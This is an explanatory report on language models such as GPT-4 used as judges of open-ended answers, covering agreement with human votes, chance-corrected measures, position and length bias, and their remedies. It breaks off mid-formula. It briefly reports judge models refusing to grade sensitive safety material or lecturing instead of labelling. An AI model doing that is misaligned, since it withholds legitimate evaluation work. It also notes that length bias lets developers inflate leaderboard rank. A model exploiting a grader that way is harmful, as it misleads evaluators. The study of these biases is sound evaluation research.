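# GPT-4 as an evaluator: accuracy, bias, cost, access, and cheaper judges as a first screen

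## Grading open-ended answers with a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Since 2023, researchers have used such models to grade answers as well as write them. The grading model, or judge, reads a question with one or more answers, written by other models or by people, and either gives a score or picks the better answer. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers use the verdicts to rank models on leaderboards, test whether a new version of a chatbot beats the old one, and check what a model writes for safety problems. In the early years, the usual judge was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. This report examines how far GPT-4's verdicts can be trusted and whether something cheaper could supply most of them.

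### Why open-ended answers are hard to grade

An open-ended answer is one with no single correct wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that begins with a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds. The correct choice is that the money supply increases, and a program can check a reply by matching a letter. The follow-up question asks for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. It has thousands of good replies, and nobody has a list of them to check against. One model wrote three nearly identical lines about the money supply, while another wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. String matching can't detect this difference, which is obvious to any reader.

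Test designers long avoided grading open-ended answers by sticking to questions with short, checkable answers. Zheng and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of what users care about. People strongly prefer a chatbot trained for conversation to the raw model it was built from, yet the standard tests of the time could barely distinguish the two.

The older way to grade free text automatically is to count how much wording an answer shares with a reference, which is a model answer written by a person. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, measures the share of the answer's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summarisation, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. Because both compare wording, they can score a wrong answer above a right one. If the reference is "The bridge is safe to cross", the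 answer "The bridge is not safe to cross" contains all six of its words but means the opposite, while "You can walk over the river without danger" means much the same as the reference but contains only one of them.

Real data show the same weakness. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of such measures and notes that a paraphrase with identical meaning can score low. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) had already listed studies in which BLEU correlated weakly with human judgment, and sometimes negatively on simplified text. Newer measures such as BERTScore convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compare those. They handle paraphrase better, but Oliva and colleagues point out that two sentences differing by a "not" can still score as similar.

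Word overlap takes very little computation, suits short answers that should stay close to a reference, and picks out plainly bad systems better than it separates good ones from middling ones. But chatbots had become good by 2023, so picking out bad systems mattered less. The method also needs a reference for every question, and Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) observe in *G-EVAL* that references for a new task are expensive to collect.

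Human ratings remain the standard against which researchers check other methods, but they are slow and costly to gather. Zheng and colleagues used 58 raters, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on a test of only 80 questions. A team that changes its model every week can't repeat that for each version. Human raters also don't always agree on which answer is better. On one set of news summaries that Liu and colleagues reused, people who compared human-written summaries with model-written ones agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

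### What a judge call contains

A judge call is one request to the model. The text of the request must contain everything specific to the case: the question, the answer or answers, the criteria, and the format for the verdict. Here is a small invented example.

| Part of the request | Text |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Compare the two answers below. Consider accuracy, and whether a ten-year-old could follow the answer. |
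| Question | Explain to a ten-year-old why leaves turn yellow in autumn. |
| Answer A | Leaves have green and yellow colouring in them all summer. In autumn the green breaks down, and then you can see the yellow. |
| Answer B | Chlorophyll catabolism during senescence unmasks the carotenoids. |
| Output format | Give one sentence of reasons. Then write A, B or TIE on a line of its own. |

The judge might write that both answers are accurate but a child could not follow B, then put the letter A on the last line. An ordinary program reads that line and adds a win for the model that wrote answer A. The judge has to follow this format because the program can't record a verdict without the letter.

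Published prompts are longer versions of this. In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues list six qualities for the judge to weigh (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and ask for a short explanation before the verdict. They also tell the judge not to let the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants influence the result, though it takes an experiment to find out whether a model follows that instruction.

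A researcher can reuse the judge for another purpose by rewriting the criteria, without retraining anything, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Zheng and colleagues name two further advantages, scale and a written explanation that readers can inspect. But the explanation can be wrong, as it was in their own bond example. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the three-paragraph answer and called it accurate. Yet in that answer, mortgage rates rise when the central bank buys bonds, and such purchases normally push rates down. The verdict was still reasonable because the rival answer was much worse, but a reader without some economics would not have noticed that the stated reason was partly false.

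### Four grading formats

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This format suits small differences because the judge can weigh the answers against each other, without a fixed standard for what earns a seven out of ten. It also directly tests whether a new version beats the old one, which is often what developers want to know.

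Comparing every pair of *n* models takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons per question, so the work grows with the square of the number of models. On an 80-question test, six models make 15 pairs and need 1,200 comparisons, while twenty models make 190 pairs and need 15,200. Showing the judge each pair in both orders, a common precaution, doubles the number of comparisons. If every model is instead compared with a single fixed opponent, the work grows only in proportion to the number of models, but two models that both beat that opponent easily may be hard to rank against each other.

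In *single-answer grading*, the judge sees one answer at a time and scores it, often from 1 to 10. Grading twenty models on 80 questions takes 1,600 calls, and adding another model takes only 80 more. Zheng and colleagues note that the judge may miss subtle differences that a side-by-side comparison would show, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. An average of 7.9 from one judge may not mean the same thing as a 7.9 from its successor. This mattered little while everybody used GPT-4, but it became a practical problem later.

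Scores also tend to bunch. Liu and colleagues found that on a five-point scale a single digit, such as 3, often dominates, and that models usually return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many answers tie. Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the reply. A language model does not simply hold a 3 in readiness. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and so to each possible score. If the allowed scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and the model gives score *sᵢ* the probability *p*(*sᵢ*), the final grade is the weighted average:

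score = Σ *p*(*sᵢ*) × *sᵢ*

These probabilities were not available from GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking it for the same score 20 times. If 12 of the 20 replies are a 3 and 8 are a 4, the grade is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. Another answer might get 3.1, so the two no longer tie. This method needs 20 samples per grade instead of one.

*Reference-guided grading* puts a correct solution into the judge's prompt alongside the answers. It suits mathematics, logic and other questions that have one correct result but can be answered in many different wordings. A judge can need the reference even for a problem it can solve. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 gave the right total when asked the question by itself. When asked to judge two wrong answers, it worked through the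 sum, arrived at the $295 that one of them had given, and declared that answer correct. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 solve each problem first, in a separate call without the answers in view, and used its solution as the reference. The method depends on the reference being right, since a wrong one can mislead the judge.

In *rubric grading*, the judge applies a written list of criteria, usually with a separate score for each. For example, the *G-EVAL* prompt for summaries defines coherence in a few sentences (a summary should build from sentence to sentence and not be "a heap of related information"), sets a scale of 1 to 5, lists the steps to follow, and ends with a blank for the score. Liu and colleagues took the definition largely from DUC, an older series of evaluations of automatic summaries, and had the model draft the steps. A rubric is useful when the tester knows what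 a good answer must contain or wants to know where an answer fell short, which a general prompt doesn't show. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their general prompt combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict, so a lively but wrong answer can be rated the same as a correct but dull one.

A judge can combine these formats, for example by comparing two answers with a reference in view or by scoring one answer against a rubric. Much published work does this without naming the format, so two studies that both report using GPT-4 as a judge may have used it for quite different tasks.

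### How GPT-4 became the usual judge

On 30 March 2023, sixteen days after the release of GPT-4, the Vicuna Team (2023), a group of students and advisers from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities, announced a small chatbot named Vicuna. They had no budget for a large human study, so they asked GPT-4 to score pairs of answers out of ten on 80 questions it had helped to write. A footnote described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". They reported that Vicuna reached 90% of the quality of OpenAI's ChatGPT, a figure they calculated by dividing Vicuna's total score by ChatGPT's.

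Even so, Liu and colleagues wrote the same year that it was increasingly popular to have a powerful model such as GPT-4 grade smaller ones. Several members of the Vicuna group then tested the idea properly in a paper with Zheng as first author, which gave the practice its name. They expected it to work because developers train models like GPT-4 on human ratings of answers, so the models already reflect a good deal of human taste. That reasoning is sensible, but it still needed to be tested.

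Language models from OpenAI and others are now routinely used as judges. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Under 1% used a language model as judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against human ratings. The study used language models to read the papers, which is a little circular, but people also labeled 110 of them and agreed with the models about 95% of the time on whether a paper used a judge. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a smaller survey checked by hand, found a similar pattern in 67 papers on how well language models signal their own uncertainty. Sixty-one used an automated method, most often a language model, to decide which answers were correct, and 14 of those 61 compared the method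 with human judgment.

An API, or application programming interface, lets a researcher's program send text to a model on a company's computers and receive the reply. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and companies usually charge by the token. One token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A snapshot is a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4-0613, that the company keeps fixed so that "performance and behavior remain consistent", according to OpenAI's *GPT-4* page.

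A model snapshot is available only as long as its owner keeps running it. OpenAI shut down the last API snapshots of GPT-4 and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, on 23 October 2026, according to both OpenAI's *Deprecations* and the independent tracker endoflife.date. People still use language models to grade open-ended answers, a practice that GPT-4 made popular.

Every verdict uses tokens, and a strong model's tokens cost more than a weak one's. A cheap judge can go first in two ways. In a cascade, it grades every item and passes those with low-confidence grades to a stronger judge or a person. In a filter, a cheap first stage discards items that look harmless or uninteresting, and the expensive judge grades only the rest.

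## Studies comparing GPT-4's verdicts with human votes

Researchers test a judge by collecting human verdicts on the same answers and counting how often the two match. In the best-known study of this kind, Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The figure is sound, but it leaves out ties and comes from a group of chatbots that differed enormously in quality, both of which make GPT-4's task look easier than it often is.

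### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The 80 MT-Bench questions fall into eight categories of ten, including writing, mathematics and coding. Every question has two turns. One question asks first for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude, and three small open models, Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA. GPT-4 compared every pair of answers in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted. Each of the 58 human raters judged answers to at least 20 questions.

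A second set of votes came from Chatbot Arena, the researchers' public website, where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better reply. The sample of 3,000 votes, out of about 30,000, came from 2,114 internet addresses. Visitors asked whatever they liked, so the test is closer to ordinary use, but nobody knows how carefully they read the answers.

On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time when neither called a tie, while two human raters agreed 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. On the second turn, GPT-4's agreement with humans was again 85% without ties and 66% with them. Agreement between humans was 82% and 67%, so GPT-4's small lead disappeared once ties were counted.

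Leaving out ties cuts the first-turn comparisons from 1,343 to 859. In the other 484, GPT-4, the human, or both called a tie, and the published rates imply that both did so only about a third of the time. When two humans were compared, the share was slightly lower, at a little over a quarter. So people and GPT-4 mostly agree about which answer is better when they have a preference, but both GPT-4 and humans agree with other humans much less often about when two answers are equally good.

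A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because individuals sometimes depart from the majority view. If nine people in ten prefer the same answer on every question, two people picked at random agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person 90% of the time. GPT-4's lead of 85% to 81% is therefore consistent with verdicts close to the majority's, and is no evidence that it judges better than a person. If people agree with each other 81% of the time, the best possible judge agrees with them between 81% and 89% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few questions or spread across all of them.

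Agreement also varied widely around the average. GPT-4 agreed with the raters about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched, rising to nearly 100% as the gap between them grew. Some gaps in this group were huge, with LLaMA winning only 2% of its coding comparisons. A team comparing this week's version of its chatbot with last week's is near the 70% end of this range, so the 85% average is a poor guide for it.

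Zheng and colleagues also showed raters GPT-4's judgment whenever it differed from their own. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of those cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, or its explanations may have persuaded them simply by being fluent. A fair test would have shown them an equally fluent case for the answer GPT-4 rejected.

The Chatbot Arena votes allow a comparison of GPT-4 with two weaker judges.

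| Judge | Comparisons where neither judge nor voter had a tie | Agreement on those | Agreement with ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,944 of 3,066 | 87% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,567 of 3,061 | 83% | 54% |
| Claude | 1,475 of 3,062 | 84% | 53% |

When the weaker judges gave a firm verdict, they agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4 did. They gave fewer firm verdicts, partly because theirs flipped more often when the two answers swapped places. This suggests that evaluators could save money by letting a cheaper model settle the comparisons on which it is firm, at least half of them here, and paying for GPT-4 only on the rest. Zheng and colleagues did not test that arrangement. GPT-3.5's 83% and GPT-4's 87% also come from different sets of comparisons, so GPT-4 might have done better than 87% on the ones GPT-3.5 settled. But when both models were firm, they gave the same verdict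 94% of the time, so relying on GPT-3.5 for those comparisons would probably have reduced agreement with people only slightly.

### Correcting for chance

Two raters who toss coins will agree half the time. A chance-corrected measure subtracts that free agreement and asks how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

GPT-4's rate of agreement with human votes can be rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. Without ties there are two possible verdicts, so Zheng and colleagues set chance at 50%, and GPT-4's 85% becomes (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. With ties there are three, so chance is 33%, and GPT-4's 66% becomes (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49.

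Corrected for chance, GPT-4's 85% agreement rate becomes 0.70, which looks less close to perfect, and its 66% rate becomes 0.49. The difficulty of matching three options by luck rather than two does not fully explain the lower rate. If it did, the corrected values would be about equal, but they are 0.21 apart. GPT-4's figures are still higher than the humans' first-turn rates of 81% and 63%, which the same correction turns into 0.62 and 0.45.

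This simple version assumes that a guesser gives every verdict equally often. Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure, instead calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gave each verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated kappa for 21 judges on MT-Bench. The judges' agreement rates ranged from 79% to 85% and their kappas from 0.38 to 0.51, so Norman and colleagues conclude that the percentage overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 points. That conclusion looks too strong, because an agreement rate of 85% gives a corrected value of 0.70 if chance agreement is a half and 0.77 if it is a third, both well above 0.51. Their percentages probably leave out ties while their kappas count them. If so, much of the gap comes from comparing two different sets of votes.

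The kappas are still informative. The highest, from a 2026 Google model, is about level with GPT-4's 2023 result with ties counted. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) likewise found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, used without extended reasoning, matched 83% of a sample of non-tied MT-Bench votes. Agreement with human votes has barely changed in three years, although models have become much better, so MT-Bench can no longer be used to distinguish good judges from excellent ones. One would expect so little change if GPT-4 was already close to the limit set by disagreement among humans.

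### Other tasks and other measures

People also ask judges to grade text other than chat answers. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compiled JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated for qualities such as grammaticality, toxicity, coherence and translation accuracy. They gave 11 models the raters' original instructions where these existed. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 as a successor to GPT-4, was usually the strongest.

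GPT-4o's agreement with human raters varied so much between datasets that an average is almost meaningless. On items with labels, its mean kappa was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.32. When judging whether an answer follows an instruction, it scored 0.84 on ordinary examples and 0.58 on examples designed to mislead a judge. When judging whether a summary is factually consistent, it scored 0.72, almost level with the 0.74 of a single human rater measured against the pooled human ratings. On one set of conversations rated for safety, it scored −0.24, which is worse than chance, while a single human scored 0.27. For items with scores, the measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the raters put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. GPT-4o averaged 0.50 on this measure, ranging from 0.17 on one set of translations to 0.82 on the steps of arithmetic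 solutions.

Refusals explain some of the bad results on safety. Models often declined to grade sensitive material or gave a lecture instead of a label, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced every unusable reply with a random one. Random replies pull scores towards zero but can't make them clearly negative. The penalty is fair in practice, because a judge that won't answer isn't useful.

All the models' scores correlated better with ratings from non-experts than with ratings from experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, but they call this speculative, and the experts may have rated harder material. All the models also matched human ratings better on text written by people than on machine-generated text. This is a drawback because model judges are mostly used to evaluate machine-generated text.

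*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used a much easier task to isolate the judge's own mistakes. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions. The judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, saw the accepted answers and only had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". Human raters agreed with their own majority 98.5% of the time, so differences in taste could explain almost none of a judge's errors.

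Even here, a judge can have a high agreement rate and still give a badly wrong score. For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and a judge marks all 100 correct, the judge agrees with the human marker 90% of the time but reports a score of 100 instead of 90 and detects none of the errors. Thakur and colleagues prefer Scott's pi, a relative of kappa that calculates the chance rate from both raters' pooled verdicts. In the example above, it is slightly below zero. In their data, the judge built on Llama-3 8B, a small open model, agreed with people more than 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59. Judges with a pi above 0.80 gave scores within about 5 points of the human ones. Thakur and colleagues also say that judges with over 90% agreement could be more than 10 points off. That is impossible on a single set of answers, because errors on fewer than 10 answers in 100 can't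 move the score by more than 10 points, so the agreement rates are presumably averages over several models.

The direction of a judge's errors therefore matters as much as their number. If half are too generous and half too harsh, they cancel out in the overall score. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that do legal research, chose OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as its judge on this basis. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa with the legal experts' majority verdict, at 0.726, compared with 0.715 for GPT-5.4. But Gemini wrongly failed more than three items for each one it wrongly passed, while GPT-5.4's ratio was only 1.3 to one. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of items, close to the experts' 67.7%.

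A judge that is equally harsh to every model can still rank them correctly, even if all its scores are wrong. Thakur and colleagues found that a program that only checks whether the accepted answer occurs somewhere in the reply ranked nine models almost exactly as people did. Its rank correlation was 0.99, on a par with GPT-4 Turbo, although its agreement with people on individual answers, measured by pi, was only 0.64. The test used trivia questions with short answers and models of very different ability, so the result does not support grading essays this way. But someone who only needs to know which model is best may not need the judge with the highest agreement.

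### Correct answers instead of preferred ones

Human votes are a questionable standard for questions that most people can't answer, because a rater with a few minutes to compare two proofs may well pick the one that looks more professional. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used no human votes in *JudgeBench*, which is a different benchmark from JUDGE-BENCH. They took difficult questions with checkable answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. When some of its answers were right and others wrong, they paired a right one with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs in which only one answer is correct and both have the same style, because the same model wrote them.

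GPT-4o judged these pairs poorly, picking the correct answer 51% of the time with a plain prompt and 57% with a prompt that had it work out its own answer first. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before replying, reached 81% at its highest setting. Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a 50% baseline for guessing, which is a little too strict. They counted a verdict as right only if it held up when the answers changed places (a tie in one of the two orders was allowed), and a judge that picked an answer at random each time would pass that test on 25% of pairs. GPT-4o therefore did better than random guessing, though it still failed on more than 40% of pairs.

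The task was hard partly because GPT-4o couldn't reliably answer the questions it was judging. When Tan and colleagues had it solve the problems directly, it got 55% right, close to its 57% as judge. Other models' overall scores for solving and judging were also close, but the two could differ widely by subject. GPT-4o was much better at judging mathematics than at doing it, and much worse at judging code than at writing it. Models also have trouble catching their own mistakes, because whatever caused the mistakes also makes them hard to spot. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on the pairs of answers from GPT-4o, but only 45% on a second set built the same way from its own right and wrong answers.

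Newer models have far surpassed the 2024 scores. Norman and colleagues recorded 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Their scoring was more lenient, with one verdict per pair, but GPT-4o got only 67% under the same rules, so most of the rise is real. In Subramanian's tests, which mainly cover cheap judges that return a label without any text, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94.7% and GPT-5.6 reached 93.1%, both with extended reasoning. Without it, GPT-5.6 dropped to 84.4%, so reasoning still helps considerably on questions of fact.

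In Norman and colleagues' comparison, the 21 judges differed by at most 0.14 in kappa on MT-Bench but by up to 0.60 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A team that picked it for its good agreement with human preferences would have had a poor judge for checking facts.

### Physicians as the standard

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on health conversations. Its grader, GPT-4.1, marks whether each answer meets criteria that physicians wrote. To check the grader, physicians marked a large sample themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between the grader and a physician ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as between two physicians. The grader's macro F1 was 0.709. The F1 score for met criteria combines the share of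 criteria marked as met that really were met with the share of really met criteria that the grader found. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for unmet criteria, so that the more common label does not dominate.

A grader can be as good as a physician without being very good. Borgohain and Mariathas examined 60,896 of the physicians' marks and found that physicians contradicted one another in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two who marked at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement between physicians is a little under 0.4.

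Differences between physicians, such as how strictly they marked, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, while about 82% was specific to the case. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed on borderline ones. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases might therefore raise agreement somewhat, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3% of the disagreement.

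*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, gives newer figures. Pairs of physicians marked the same answers independently, then settled their disagreements in a review to produce a final label for each of 997 items. Nine grader set-ups had F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851 against those labels, all higher than the physicians' F1 with each other, which was 0.756. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough for a hospital or university to run itself, very narrowly scored highest, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored lowest.

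This does not mean that the graders were better than the physicians, because Hisada and colleagues compared the graders with settled labels but the physicians with each other. That is a harder test, since either physician can be wrong. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items that both had marked. On the rest, exactly one of the two must match the final label, because a criterion is either met or not. If the review left the agreed labels alone, the average physician matched the final label on 75.6% plus half of the remaining 24.4%, or about 88% of items. This estimate is generous because the physicians' own marks went into the labels, but it puts them roughly level with the best graders and perhaps slightly ahead.

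### Shared errors and newer answers

GPT-4's agreement with human votes is evidence of accuracy only if the votes are right. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that a judge and a human rater may agree because they share a bias. In the bond example from the MT-Bench paper, GPT-4 praised an answer that got the direction of mortgage rates wrong. A rater who knew no economics would probably have liked that answer too, and the study would have counted their agreement as a success. Finding such an error requires an independent check, such as JudgeBench's answer keys or a specialist with time to look things up, because more votes from similar raters can't reveal it.

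An agreement rate also depends on which answers were graded. The 2023 figures for GPT-4 come from answers by models that are very weak by today's standards, and GPT-4's own answers were the best among them. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the rest are probably harder to spot. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested whether a judge's error rate stays the same as the models it grades improve. Li used attempts by 35 publicly released coding agents, which are language models that repair software in several steps, to fix 250 real faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Running each project's own tests shows whether a repair worked, so Li could count a judge's errors without asking people.

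The judges accepted a larger share of failed repairs from more capable agents, and the same pattern appeared in eight set-ups of a different coding agent. For example, an old and a new version might each repair 50 faults out of 100. If a judge accepted all the good repairs, a fifth of the old version's bad ones and two fifths of the new version's, it would count 60 successes for the old version and 70 for the new, although the new version was no better. In 8 of Li's 60 comparisons between versions, the judge's verdicts alone indicated an improvement that the software tests could not establish.

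When Li measured the judge's error rates on the old version and used them to correct the results for the next version, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

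## Controlled tests of preference for order and length

Agreement rates show how often a judge errs but not why. To look for a cause, researchers change something that should not matter, such as which answer comes first, and see whether the verdict changes. These experiments need no human votes, because a judge that prefers a different answer when their order is reversed must be wrong at least once.

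### The swap test

In a swap test, the judge compares the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, then gave the pairs to three judges.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Changed verdict, favouring the first place | Changed verdict, favouring the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
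| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Zheng and colleagues warn that this test is hard, because both answers came from the same model and sometimes even a person could not tell which was better. The bias was still real, since GPT-4's changed verdicts favoured the answer shown first six times as often as the one shown second. If it had changed its verdicts only for trivial reasons, they should have favoured each position about equally often. But the test probably exaggerates how often the bias would alter a verdict in ordinary use.

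Part of Claude-v1's bias apparently came from a preference for the label "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, and its inconsistent verdicts now favoured the second answer more often than the first. Renaming made almost no difference to GPT-4.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, ran the swap test on answers from different models to the 80 questions from the Vicuna announcement. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna's answers with ChatGPT's, its results conflicted on 37 questions (46.3%). Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as the judge, the results conflicted on 82.5% of questions, and Vicuna's win rate rose from 2.5% when its answer came first to 82.5% when it came second. The prompt told both judges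 not to let the order affect them.

ChatGPT favoured the answer in second place here, whereas GPT-3.5, the model behind it, had favoured the answer in first place in the MT-Bench test. The prompts may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues used the original Vicuna prompt, which asks for scores before the explanation, while Zheng and colleagues asked for the explanation first. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't look up a model's position bias once and use that figure to correct every later result.

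GPT-4 gave conflicting results less often as the gap between the two scores widened. When it compared Vicuna with Alpaca, a much weaker model, its results conflicted on only 4 of 80 questions.

### What the remedies do

The cautious remedy is to ask the judge to compare each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did for their agreement figures. This makes the result independent of the order, apart from random variation in the judge, but it does not improve the judge. In the MT-Bench test, it would have turned the 35% of pairs on which GPT-4 was inconsistent into ties.

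A cheaper remedy is to ask once, in a random order. Each verdict still depends on position just as much, so the judge would do no better on a swap test. But over many questions each model comes first about half the time, and the advantage cancels out. In the comparison between Vicuna and ChatGPT, random order would have given Vicuna a win rate of about 37.5% with GPT-4 as judge. Random order is good enough for ranking models on a large test, but not for deciding which of two particular answers is better.

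Zheng and colleagues also put three worked examples in the prompt: one where A was better, one where B was better, and a tie. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. They did not make it their default, partly because it lengthened the prompts and partly because a judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would give the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped.

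Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three human raters on the 80 questions. GPT-4 matched that verdict 52.7% of the time with the original prompt and 56.5% when it had to explain before scoring. Averaging six such gradings in the same order raised agreement to 60.9%. Averaging three in each order raised it to 62.5%, so balancing the order added only 1.6 points, or about one question. ChatGPT gained 3.1 points from the same change.

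They then gave human raters the 16 questions on which GPT-4's six verdicts varied most, and accuracy rose to 73.8%. That figure is probably too high, because the human verdicts appear to be the same majority votes used as the answer key, which would make those 16 questions correct automatically. If so, GPT-4 had been wrong on 9 of the 16, compared with 21 of the other 64. So unstable verdicts are a useful but imperfect sign of which cases a person should check.

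Declaring a tie can also lower a judge's score. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested the rule on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. It raised the agreement of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with people from 63.5% to 68.2%, but GPT-4o's only from 65.0% to 66.5%. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, GPT-4o's score fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

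Much of that fall comes from the scoring. When a judge changes its choice after a swap, it is right in one of the two orders, so a single call gets the pair right half the time on average. The tie rule scores every such pair as wrong, because a tie is never the correct answer on LLMBar. An evaluator who only wants a win rate can avoid this loss by counting each conflict as half a win for each answer.

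### The repeated-list test

Length is harder to test than order, because lengthening an answer usually changes what it contains. Zheng and colleagues tried to add length without content. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so a list of five items became ten. A judge failed the test if it rated the padded version as better.

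GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All the judges correctly returned a tie when the two answers were identical, so the weaker ones were responding to the padding rather than picking at random.

The difference between GPT-4 and the other two is far too large to be due to chance, but 23 answers are too few to measure GPT-4's own failure rate precisely. Two failures are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The padding was also crude. A judge may detect that a list repeats itself and still overrate an answer that uses four paragraphs to make a point that needs only two.

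### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard for chatbots. Each model answers the same 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers. Its designers originally did not correct for length because they found that people had similar biases.

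Answer length had a very large effect on win rates. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, compared brief and detailed answers from the same models. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it wrote briefly and 64.3% when it wrote at length. Developers who know about this bias can exploit it to raise a model's rank on an automatic leaderboard.

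Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a probability from several factors. For a model *m*, a baseline *b* and a question *x*, the prediction is:

P(judge prefers *m*) = logistic(model term + length term + question term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵗ), turns any number *t* into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers give more than 50%, and negative numbers less. The three terms are:

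- **Model:** θₘ − θ_b, the general advantage of the model over the baseline.
- **Length:** φ × tanh(*d* / *s*), where *d* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length counts for less and less. The weight φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
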